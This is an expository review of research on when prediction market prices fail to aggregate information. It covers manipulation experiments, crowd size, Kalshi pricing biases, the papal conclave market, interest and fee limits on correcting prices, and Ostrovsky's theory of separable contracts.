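Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such errors last. They randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money platform, into three groups. They bought enough YES to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, bought enough NO to lower it by 5 in another, and left the third alone. The first two groups therefore started about 10 points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

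The trades contained no information, so in an efficient market their effect should have disappeared. But traders could earn very little by reversing them. Manifold's users could convert 100 units of its currency into a $1 donation to charity, and the researchers chose markets where a 5-point move cost no more than $2. A trader who reversed such a move near a price of 50% could expect to earn about 10 cents for charity. The average market had only 25 cents' worth of trading in the previous day.

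Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model of risk-averse traders who have limited wealth. In a simulation with 11 traders, the traders reverse only about 40% of a 5-point manipulation, even after everyone has had ample time to respond. A larger group reverses more because it has more money to trade with. Traders who treat the price as evidence reverse less because the manipulation changes their own estimates.

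The experiment broadly agrees with the model. In markets with at least the median number of traders, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with a sixth in the others. Nearly half closed in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, which gave traders an independent estimate. Both differences fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, and markets with more traders may also differ in other ways.

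The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points. The initial gap of 8 points shrank but did not close in the six days for which they had complete data, so real money alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem. A larger reward might, since somebody in the 2020 Iowa election market reversed a $512 push on the Biden contract within two hours.

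This evidence doesn't directly refute Hanson and Oprea, because the other traders on Manifold had no warning of the manipulation and the stakes were too low to make becoming informed worthwhile. But the evidence does show that manipulation doesn't automatically make prices more accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also presents laboratory evidence against the view that prediction markets are robust to manipulation.

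### Do larger markets have better prices?

The effect of a market's size is hard to measure because size and accuracy influence each other. A badly priced market attracts people who hope to profit from the error, so comparing large markets with small ones can make the large ones look worse than they are. Popular questions may also be easier or harder to forecast than obscure ones.

*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) compares Betfair exchange prices for 271 matches played from 2008 to 2013 at the Queen's Club tennis tournament, held in London every June. In even-numbered years, the tournament clashes with soccer's World Cup or European Championship, so the crowd of bettors shrinks for a reason unrelated to the tennis. In those years, trades were 18% less frequent before matches and 15% less frequent during them, while the average size of a trade did not change significantly.

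| | Before matches, no soccer | Before matches, soccer | During matches, no soccer | During matches, soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and outcome | 0.331 | 0.373 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| AUC | 0.894 | 0.803 | 0.909 | 0.826 |

Prices were less accurate in the soccer years. The average gap between price and outcome was 13% larger before matches and 16% larger during them. The two sets of tournaments had similar players, judging by their rankings.

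The effect is suspiciously large, however. In the running example, losing 18% of the noise traders would drive out one of the four insiders and increase the average gap by about 0.004. The increase in the tennis data was ten times as large. Part of it may be luck, because the study covers only three tournaments of each kind. In the years without soccer, favorites won even more often than their prices implied, and a good run for favorites makes any set of prices look more accurate. Prices were better calibrated in the soccer years.

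Brown and Yang could not identify the bettors, so they also could not determine why a larger crowd might help. The additional bettors may have known something themselves, or their money may have encouraged others to study the players, build models, or bet from courtside before television viewers saw the latest point. The soccer may have distracted well-informed bettors as well as casual ones.

Tetlock's study found, by contrast, that prices in liquid markets, where trading is easier, were no better calibrated than prices in illiquid ones, and their resolution was often worse. The study covers contracts on sports and stock indexes that TradeSports, an order-book exchange, listed between 2003 and 2006. Tetlock measured liquidity by the gap between bids and offers, the number of contracts on offer, and trading volume.

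Liquidity might only appear to make prices less informative, because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news. To address this, Tetlock looked at changes in liquidity that coincided with activity in unrelated markets. For example, when sports trading was busy, stock-index markets became less liquid, perhaps because some traders were distracted, and stock-index prices became more informative. Greater liquidity went with less informative prices in all six of Tetlock's tests, significantly so in four. One estimate implies that a contract priced at 75 with a 2-point gap between bid and offer would be priced at 83 if the gap were 4 points. Tetlock measures how informative prices are by their distance from 50, so the result depends on liquid and illiquid markets being about equally well calibrated.

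Tetlock's explanation is that many people who post offers don't realize how much others know. When trades came in bursts during a game or a trading day, people whose offers were waiting in the order book lost an average of more than 1% of the contract's full value. Before the event began, they gained about 1%. Uninformed traders can therefore add depth as well as noise. Their offers attract informed traders, but a buyer has to buy every contract offered at 74 cents before the price can rise to 75.

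Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, analyzed more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 election campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three.

These figures do not mean that larger exchanges have worse prices. *The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed more niche contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. After accounting for the type of question, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, though PredictIt remained more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were not more accurate. This accuracy measure is crude because it counts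 a price of 51 cents as just as accurate as a price of 99 cents when the event happens. On the presidential race, PredictIt had a worse Brier score than Kalshi or Polymarket.

Heavy trading did not keep prices consistent across exchanges. Good Authority reports that on 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of the Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1. Arbitrage opportunities grew as the election approached and attention peaked. Price moves in the national presidential market also often reversed, and Clinton and Huang think traders may have been overreacting to news.

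The effect of uninformed trading is easier to see when one person clearly knows more than everyone else. *Crowds Believe in You* examines 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own goals, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The goals succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points in markets about other events. The markets were not overpriced when they opened but became so within a day of trading, even when the person with the goal never traded. That person's trades later accounted for 38% of the price's movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about other events.

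### Overpayment for YES on Kalshi

In Kyle's model, market makers break even because they recover from noise traders what they lose to the insider. Bartlett and O'Hara studied how this works on Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets. They compared markets on a single company or person, where somebody may have private information, with markets on stock indexes, asset prices and economic statistics, where that is less likely.

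As expected, orders in the single-name markets had a larger price impact, and nearly all of it was permanent, which suggests it came from information. The gap between market makers' buying and selling prices was only modestly wider, although they would normally widen it much more to protect themselves. The gap couldn't have protected them anyway, because they usually held their contracts until the outcome was known, so a trade with an informed person could cost them most of a dollar.

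They still made more money in the single-name markets, because traders paid too much for YES. At every price level, YES won less often than its price implied. Those who had posted offers, whether firms or individuals, won on 63.4% of the contracts. They earned 16.34 cents on each winning contract and lost 23.13 cents on each losing one, for an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in the broader markets. Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that optimistic buyers of YES cover the losses that informed traders impose on market makers, and that the overpayment is largest where informed trading is most severe.

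In the Bezos market, takers lost about $98,000 on the YES contracts they bought. That was enough for the people on the other side to cover a loss of almost 27 cents on each NO contract that takers bought. Takers presumably bought some of those NO contracts because of the tip from Miami.

Market makers can still lose money when many informed traders arrive. In single-name markets priced between 30 and 70 cents, a run of orders on one side predicted losses for market makers, mainly in markets that resolved to NO. When the flow was most one-sided, its direction also helped predict the outcome. Neither pattern appeared in the broader markets. This supports Kyle's idea that order flow carries information, but only in markets where some traders are likely to be informed.

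The losses that fund informed trading are large. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that professional traders captured most of the profits, and most accounts on Polymarket lose money as well. But on Kalshi, some of the losers' money goes into overpriced YES contracts, which makes the price a less accurate forecast. In Kyle's model, competing market makers would sell YES until the overpricing disappeared. On Kalshi they have not done so, perhaps because selling YES ties up money until the event is settled. Several of the largest stock-trading firms also stayed off Kalshi during the study period, partly because they could not insure their positions.

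## When a large crowd still gives a poor price

Traders on Kalshi kept overpaying for YES even in markets that attracted plenty of money, so volume alone does not correct a price. Some traders must know something relevant to the outcome, and they must outweigh any bias in the market. They must also earn more by correcting the price than they could by putting their money elsewhere, and their trades must reveal to one another what they know. A market can fail to meet any of these conditions, and a larger crowd helps with only some of them.

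### Nobody who trades knows the answer

On May 8, 2025, the cardinals of the Catholic Church elected Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV. Before white smoke signaled a successful vote, his price was between 1 and 2 cents on both Kalshi and Polymarket (CNN, 2025). The crowd was sizable. Axios' *Papal betting markets put their money on the next Pope* (2025) reported $3 million in volume on Polymarket on April 22, the day after Pope Francis died. By the end, volume was around $30 million, according to Silver Bulletin's *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, written by the forecaster Nate Silver, a consultant to Polymarket. Bets on candidates other than Prevost totaled more than $28 million (CoinDesk, 2025). The favorite, Pietro Parolin, stood at 28 cents.

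A low price on the winner does not by itself show that traders made a mistake. About 1.5% of events that trade at 1.5 cents should happen, and dozens of cardinals were plausible candidates. The favorite traded at 28 cents, which means traders gave a 72% chance that somebody else would win.

The market did better than an uninformed guess by one standard score and worse by another. Roughly 130 cardinals were young enough to vote, so giving each an equal chance would have put Prevost at 0.8%, about half the market's figure. The market's log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the winner, was 4.2, better than the 4.9 for equal chances. Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for all candidates, so the 28% on Parolin counts against the market, which scores at least 1.05, worse than the 0.99 for equal chances. One conclave is too little evidence to judge the market's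 accuracy. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN that papal markets should be among the least well calibrated, since they get a new data point only every decade or two.

The price changes on the second day of the conclave are better evidence that traders knew little. When the white smoke appeared, the cardinals had already chosen Prevost, but nobody outside knew who had won. Parolin's price rose sharply, presumably because traders took a quick decision as good news for the favorites. Silver considers this inference reasonable for anyone who has identified the favorites correctly, but the traders had not.

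In Kyle's model, prices can move a lot without any informed traders if market makers wrongly believe that one insider is present. If they know that nobody is informed, they ignore the order flow and the price stays where it opened. In the running example, where an insider's estimates would have a standard deviation of 20 cents, the mistaken belief lets noise trading alone move the price by typically 10 cents. A crowd four times as large does not change this figure, because market makers move the price less per contract, which offsets the extra noise trading. Silver describes a similar feedback loop in the conclave market, where the press wrote about the favorites and traders assumed that somebody else knew something.

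Some people outside the market may have known more. On May 7, three researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published an analysis of the cardinals' ties, based on who served together in Vatican bodies and who had consecrated whom as a bishop. *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025) reports that Prevost held an unusually strong position in this network. He ranked first by status, which measures ties to well-connected cardinals, but not by information or alliances (The Faculty Lounge, *Networking The Conclave*, 2025). Three names drawn at random from 130 would include the winner only about 2% of the time, so the result is hard to dismiss as luck. But unsuccessful analyses get much less attention afterward, and the researchers had said they were not claiming to predict the outcome.

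The Tablet's *A pope of communion* describes how its author, a television commentator on the conclave, became certain that Prevost would win but generally avoided making predictions in public. A market can use such knowledge only if the people who have it are willing to bet, and some Catholics consider it immoral to bet on a papal election.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) finds the same weakness on a larger scale, using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket and 208 geopolitical events, each dated by its first report. One day ahead, prices correctly predicted only 56% of the geopolitical events, but all 51 of the central-bank decisions in the study. Central banks usually prepare investors for what they will do, whereas governments planning a military strike try to keep the date secret.

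Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, so a high price meant that the event was likely but not that it was imminent. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on dates, but once the current price was taken into account, no group's trades helped to predict whether an event would happen within days. The traders therefore do not seem to have included a hidden minority who were skilled at predicting timing.

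### Traders share a bias and too few oppose it

Noise traders' orders average zero in Kyle's model. Suppose instead that they lean toward YES by m contracts and that market makers do not know this. N insiders know both the contract's value v and the size of the lean. If each of the others orders x′ contracts, an insider who orders x expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λm − λ(N − 1)x′ − λx)x

Since all the insiders face the same problem, they all choose the same order:

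x = (v − p₀ − λm)/((N + 1)λ)

Adding the N orders to the lean gives an expected price of

p₀ + N(v − p₀)/(N + 1) + λm/(N + 1)

The first two terms are the expected price without a lean, so the distortion is λm/(N + 1). The insiders trade against the lean but offset only part of it, because each additional contract lowers their profit per contract on the whole order. If they know v but do not foresee the lean, they order the usual amount and the distortion is the full λm. The table shows both cases for a lean of 3,000 contracts in the running example, where noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts.

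| Insiders | Price impact (cents per contract) | Distortion if insiders foresee the lean (cents) | Distortion if they do not (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 18 |

If the number of insiders stays the same, a larger crowd of the same kind makes the distortion worse. When the crowd quadruples, the lean also quadruples, to 12,000 contracts, but the random part of noise trading only doubles, so market makers halve λ. As a result, λm doubles, and the distortion left by four insiders who foresee the lean rises from 4.8 cents to 9.6 cents.

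The bias also makes information more valuable, which should attract competitors. With a lean of 3,000 contracts, each of the four insiders earns $49 on average, compared with $20 without the lean. A shared bias can therefore last only if something keeps more informed traders away, such as a cap on stakes or a shortage of people who could know the answer.

The Manifold markets in *Crowds Believe in You*, where people asked whether they would achieve their own goals, had such a shortage. Their prices were too high by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.4 points in markets that ended between 20% and 80%. Nearly all the markets about goals opened at 50%, and people achieved just 44% of these goals, but observers lowered the price by an average of only 0.8 points within a day. If the person with the goal never traded, observers raised the price slightly. In markets about other events, observers lowered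 the price by an average of 4.5 points within a day, toward the rate at which such events usually happen.

Laboratory research would suggest the opposite, since people are usually less optimistic about others' plans than about their own. Observers on Manifold may have sided with the person, or they may have treated a stated goal as evidence because they had no other information. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, were not overpriced.

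The best-informed trader in such a market is the person with the goal, who often waits to trade. Nearly half of the price correction that came from these people happened on the final day. In these markets, neither experienced traders nor traders who had previously interacted with the person picked the winning side more often than strangers did, although experienced traders did so in markets about other events.

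A larger crowd seems to have helped a little. The bias, measured relative to markets about other events, was 3.5 points overall and 2.3 points in markets with at least 15 observers, though goals that attract many observers may also differ in kind. Removing the bias would not make these prices good forecasts. A correction based on earlier markets improved later Brier scores by only 1.5%, because most of the error arose because prices didn't distinguish well between people who would succeed and people who wouldn't.

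Prices in political markets, where people bet real money, have a different bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting the equation

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the price of YES and P is how often such contracts paid out. If a is zero and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is greater than 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favorites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. The table shows b for Kalshi.

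| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 2 days to 1 week | More than 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With b at 1.83 and a at zero, a political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out, so buying it has an expected profit of 13 cents. Kalshi's fee on such a contract is about 1.5 cents and a week's interest on 70 cents is negligible, so neither explains why traders don't take this profit. Le suggests that people with strong and opposing convictions trade heavily on both sides and keep prices away from the extremes, but presents this as a hypothesis.

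Larger trades do not seem to fix the problem. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. In standard models, larger trades carry more information, so their prices should have been closer to the truth. The pattern was weaker on Polymarket, where it could be due to chance.

The political result may also rest on few independent events, despite the number of trades. Many of the contracts depended on the 2024 US election, and when favorites win in many linked contests, prices look too close to 50% in all of them. Le groups contracts on the same event, but this does not account for a national swing that affects many events. Contracts on the Electoral College had some of the highest b values. Polymarket's political prices were also compressed, with an average b of 1.45, but its users were betting on many of the same races.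 Still, Le also found compression in contracts on governors and on New York's mayor, so the 2024 presidential race probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Correcting the price does not pay

Informed traders who see a pricing error and have enough money to correct it can sometimes earn more by leaving it alone. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within two years, and safe assets yield 4% a year. A dollar in the safe asset grows to $1.0816 over the two years. A NO contract pays 98 cents on average, so it beats the safe asset only if it costs less than 98/1.0816, or 90.6 cents, which means YES must cost more than 9.4 cents. An informed trader who cares only about average returns will therefore ignore a YES price of 9 cents, even though it is more than four times too high.

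In general, if the event has probability q, the safe return is r a year and the contract settles in T years, buying NO beats the safe asset only when the price of YES is above

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

and buying YES does so only when its price is below q/(1 + r)^T. Between these limits, the informed trader does nothing.

| Time to settlement | Prices ignored if the true chance is 2% (cents) | Prices ignored if the true chance is 50% (cents) |
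|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 to 3.0 | 49.5 to 50.5 |
| 1 year | 1.9 to 5.8 | 48.1 to 51.9 |
| 2 years | 1.8 to 9.4 | 46.2 to 53.8 |
| 5 years | 1.6 to 19.5 | 41.1 to 58.9 |

The range is lopsided for an unlikely event because a bet against it ties up almost a dollar to earn a few cents, while a bet on it ties up very little. Long shots can therefore stay overpriced, and favorites underpriced, more easily than the reverse. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, credits this analysis to the economist Werner Antweiler. The calculation shows only which errors can persist. Something else, such as a taste for long shots, has to push the price to 9 cents first.

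Maresca also describes evidence from Intrade, an earlier exchange, where Page and Clemen (2013) studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement. More than 100 days ahead, prices of 20 and 80 cents were too close to 50 cents by 4.7 to 10.9 points. The interest traders lose by tying up their money explains only part of this. At 4% a year, it would account for about 1 cent on a contract priced at 80 cents with 100 days to go, and about 3 cents with a year to go. For lost returns to explain the rest, traders would need to be able to earn much more than 4% elsewhere.

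Fees widen the range of errors that nobody corrects. According to Le, Kalshi charges 7% of p(1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars, and rounds the total up. In the two-year example, this fee raises the limit from 9.4 to 10 cents. The fee is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it is 1.75 cents per contract, so a one-cent error there is not worth correcting even if the market closes tomorrow.

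Both large exchanges now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, when Maresca wrote, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. In the two-year example, interest of 3.25% would lower the limit from 9.4 cents to about 3.5 cents if the price held steady. Even with that interest, the limit would be about 14 cents for a trader who could earn 10% a year in the stock market.

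No market with a long enough horizon had yet settled under these policies, so Maresca simulated such markets with traders run by GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, which each trader estimated from their own 200 random draws. After ten rounds of trading, they put their remaining cash into a safe asset, a risky one or both. The contract settled in either four days or two years, with or without interest on positions, and Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination.

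| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between bids and offers (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The longer horizon added 0.72 points to the error, compared with about 6 points in a version of Antweiler's model fitted to the same conditions. Paying interest removed 83% of the added error. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, perhaps because distant events are also harder to forecast.

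The small error offers limited reassurance because there was little to correct. All ten simulated traders had good, unbiased information, and nobody was pushing the price the wrong way. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs. The fall in the share of wealth invested, from 75% to 17%, matters more for real markets because it leaves much less money to bet against a biased crowd. Paying interest restored most of that investment.

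When correcting a price offers a low return, more participants help only if some of them have worse alternatives for their money or enjoy betting enough to accept that return. Even a thousand informed traders won't correct the price if they could all earn more elsewhere.

### The traders know the answer together, but the contract hides it

A price can also stay wrong when information is free and correct and every trader would profit from using it. This happens with a contract that pays $1 if two fair coins match, when each of two traders has seen a different coin. Both value the contract at 50 cents whatever they saw, so neither trades, and neither can learn what the other saw from the lack of trading.

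Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, worked out which contracts can fail in this way. The definition concerns a contract with value X and traders who start with the same beliefs P about which states of the world are possible. The contract is non-separable if there are some starting beliefs P and some price v for which two conditions hold:

1. X might differ from v.
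2. Whatever has happened, every trader's estimate of X, given what that trader has seen, is exactly v.

If no such beliefs and price exist, the contract is separable. In the coin example, v is 50 cents and X is always either $0 or $1, so both conditions hold.

Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by all the traders' combined information as the end of trading nears. This is true in every equilibrium, both in a market like Kyle's and in one with an automated market maker that uses a scoring rule. For a non-separable contract, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price does not approach that value.

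The proof for automated market makers uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every trade and updates their beliefs about the contract's value after each one. Those beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the contract could still be worth two different amounts. If the contract is separable, at least one trader can then expect to profit by moving the price, and that expected profit does not shrink to zero in later rounds. A trader who never took this opportunity would not be maximizing profit, so the beliefs can settle only on the correct value.

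Small changes in a contract can determine whether a large crowd gives a poor price. A contract on whether a bill will pass both the House and the Senate pays in only one of the four possible combinations of votes, and Ostrovsky shows that such contracts are separable. A trader who learns that the House will reject the bill values the contract at zero and sells. A contract on whether the two chambers will vote the same way has the same structure as the matching coins. An operator could avoid the problem by listing a separate contract on each chamber, which would give each trader something to trade on.

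Complete failure also requires both coins to be exactly fair. If everyone knows that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, the trader who has seen the second coin thinks the chance of a match is either 60% or 40%, and moves the price to 60 or 40 cents. The other trader can then infer how the second coin landed and move the price to $0 or $1. But if the first coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first move is only one cent, which is easy to miss among noise trades.

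An operator usually cannot check in advance whether a contract is separable, because that depends on what the traders know. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that very few contracts are separable for every way knowledge can be divided among traders. In the coin example, adding a thousand traders who have each seen only one coin would not improve the price, but adding one who has seen both would correct it.

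Laboratory experiments can test how well traders combine information, because the experimenter decides who knows what. In the best-known early study, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder (1988) used three possible states. When the third state was the true one, some traders learned that it was not the first and others that it was not the second, so they could identify it only by combining their information. Prices converged on the right answer when each state had its own contract. They also converged when there was a single asset that paid every trader the same amount in a given state, but not when the amount differed between traders. As in Ostrovsky's theory, whether prices combined the information depended on the contract as well as on what the traders knew.

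Research Outreach's *Information aggregation in Arrow-Debreu markets* (2020) describes a harder test by Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan, based on a puzzle about red and black hats. Twelve traders form three groups, and each trader can see the other groups' colors but not their own. The contracts pay according to how many groups are red. If all three are red, every trader sees two red groups and thinks the total is two or three. If only two were red, the traders in those groups would see one red group and would be willing to pay for the contract on one. Since nobody does, traders can work out that all three groups are red.

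Prices reached the right answer only in later rounds, once traders had experience. Even then, when the experimenters asked them after trading, most traders could not say how many groups were red. A few people who understood the puzzle were apparently enough to move the price. This is encouraging for markets on recurring questions, but less so for one-time events, where traders have no earlier rounds to learn from.

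In other experiments, including those by Brice Corgnet and colleagues, prices stayed far from what the traders jointly knew. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* interprets the later laboratory evidence as showing that prices improve when more traders are better informed, or better at analyzing the same information, and not simply because a market averages many small pieces of information. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, estimated that prices in a large set of experimental markets reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

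Even a separable contract's price can fail to reflect what traders know if they are unsure what probabilities to use and avoid bets whose odds they cannot judge. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) proved this and confirmed it in an experiment with prediction markets. They also found that the market maker's opening price could affect how much information the final price contained, which does not happen in Ostrovsky's theory.

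Stock prices may have similar limits. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, estimates that a typical investor's own information is much more informative than the price. Bond applies a formula to financial data rather than observing what investors know, and stocks, unlike prediction market contracts, have no settlement date that forces the price to the right value. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that large, active markets automatically combine what everyone knows.

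### Telling the conditions apart

One market can have several of these problems. Manifold's markets on personal goals had both a shared bias and a shortage of knowledge, and a political contract that resolves far in the future could have both a bias and a high cost of correcting it. The signs in the table are reasons to suspect that a price is wrong, but they don't prove it.

| Condition | Step that fails | Would more participants help? | Sign an outsider could see |
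|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who trades knows | No informed orders reach the market | Only if someone among them knows | A secretive decision, and prices that follow press coverage |
| Traders share a bias and too few oppose it | Informed orders are too small to offset the lean | Informed ones would; more with the same bias make it worse | Prices on similar past questions missed in the same direction |
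| Correction does not pay | Informed traders leave the error alone | Only if they accept lower returns or have lower costs | A distant settlement date, high fees, little or no interest on positions |
| The contract hides what traders jointly know | Traders cannot infer one another's information from the price | Not if they hold the same separate pieces; one person with all the pieces would | A payout that depends on how several facts combine, and a price that barely moves as people learn them |
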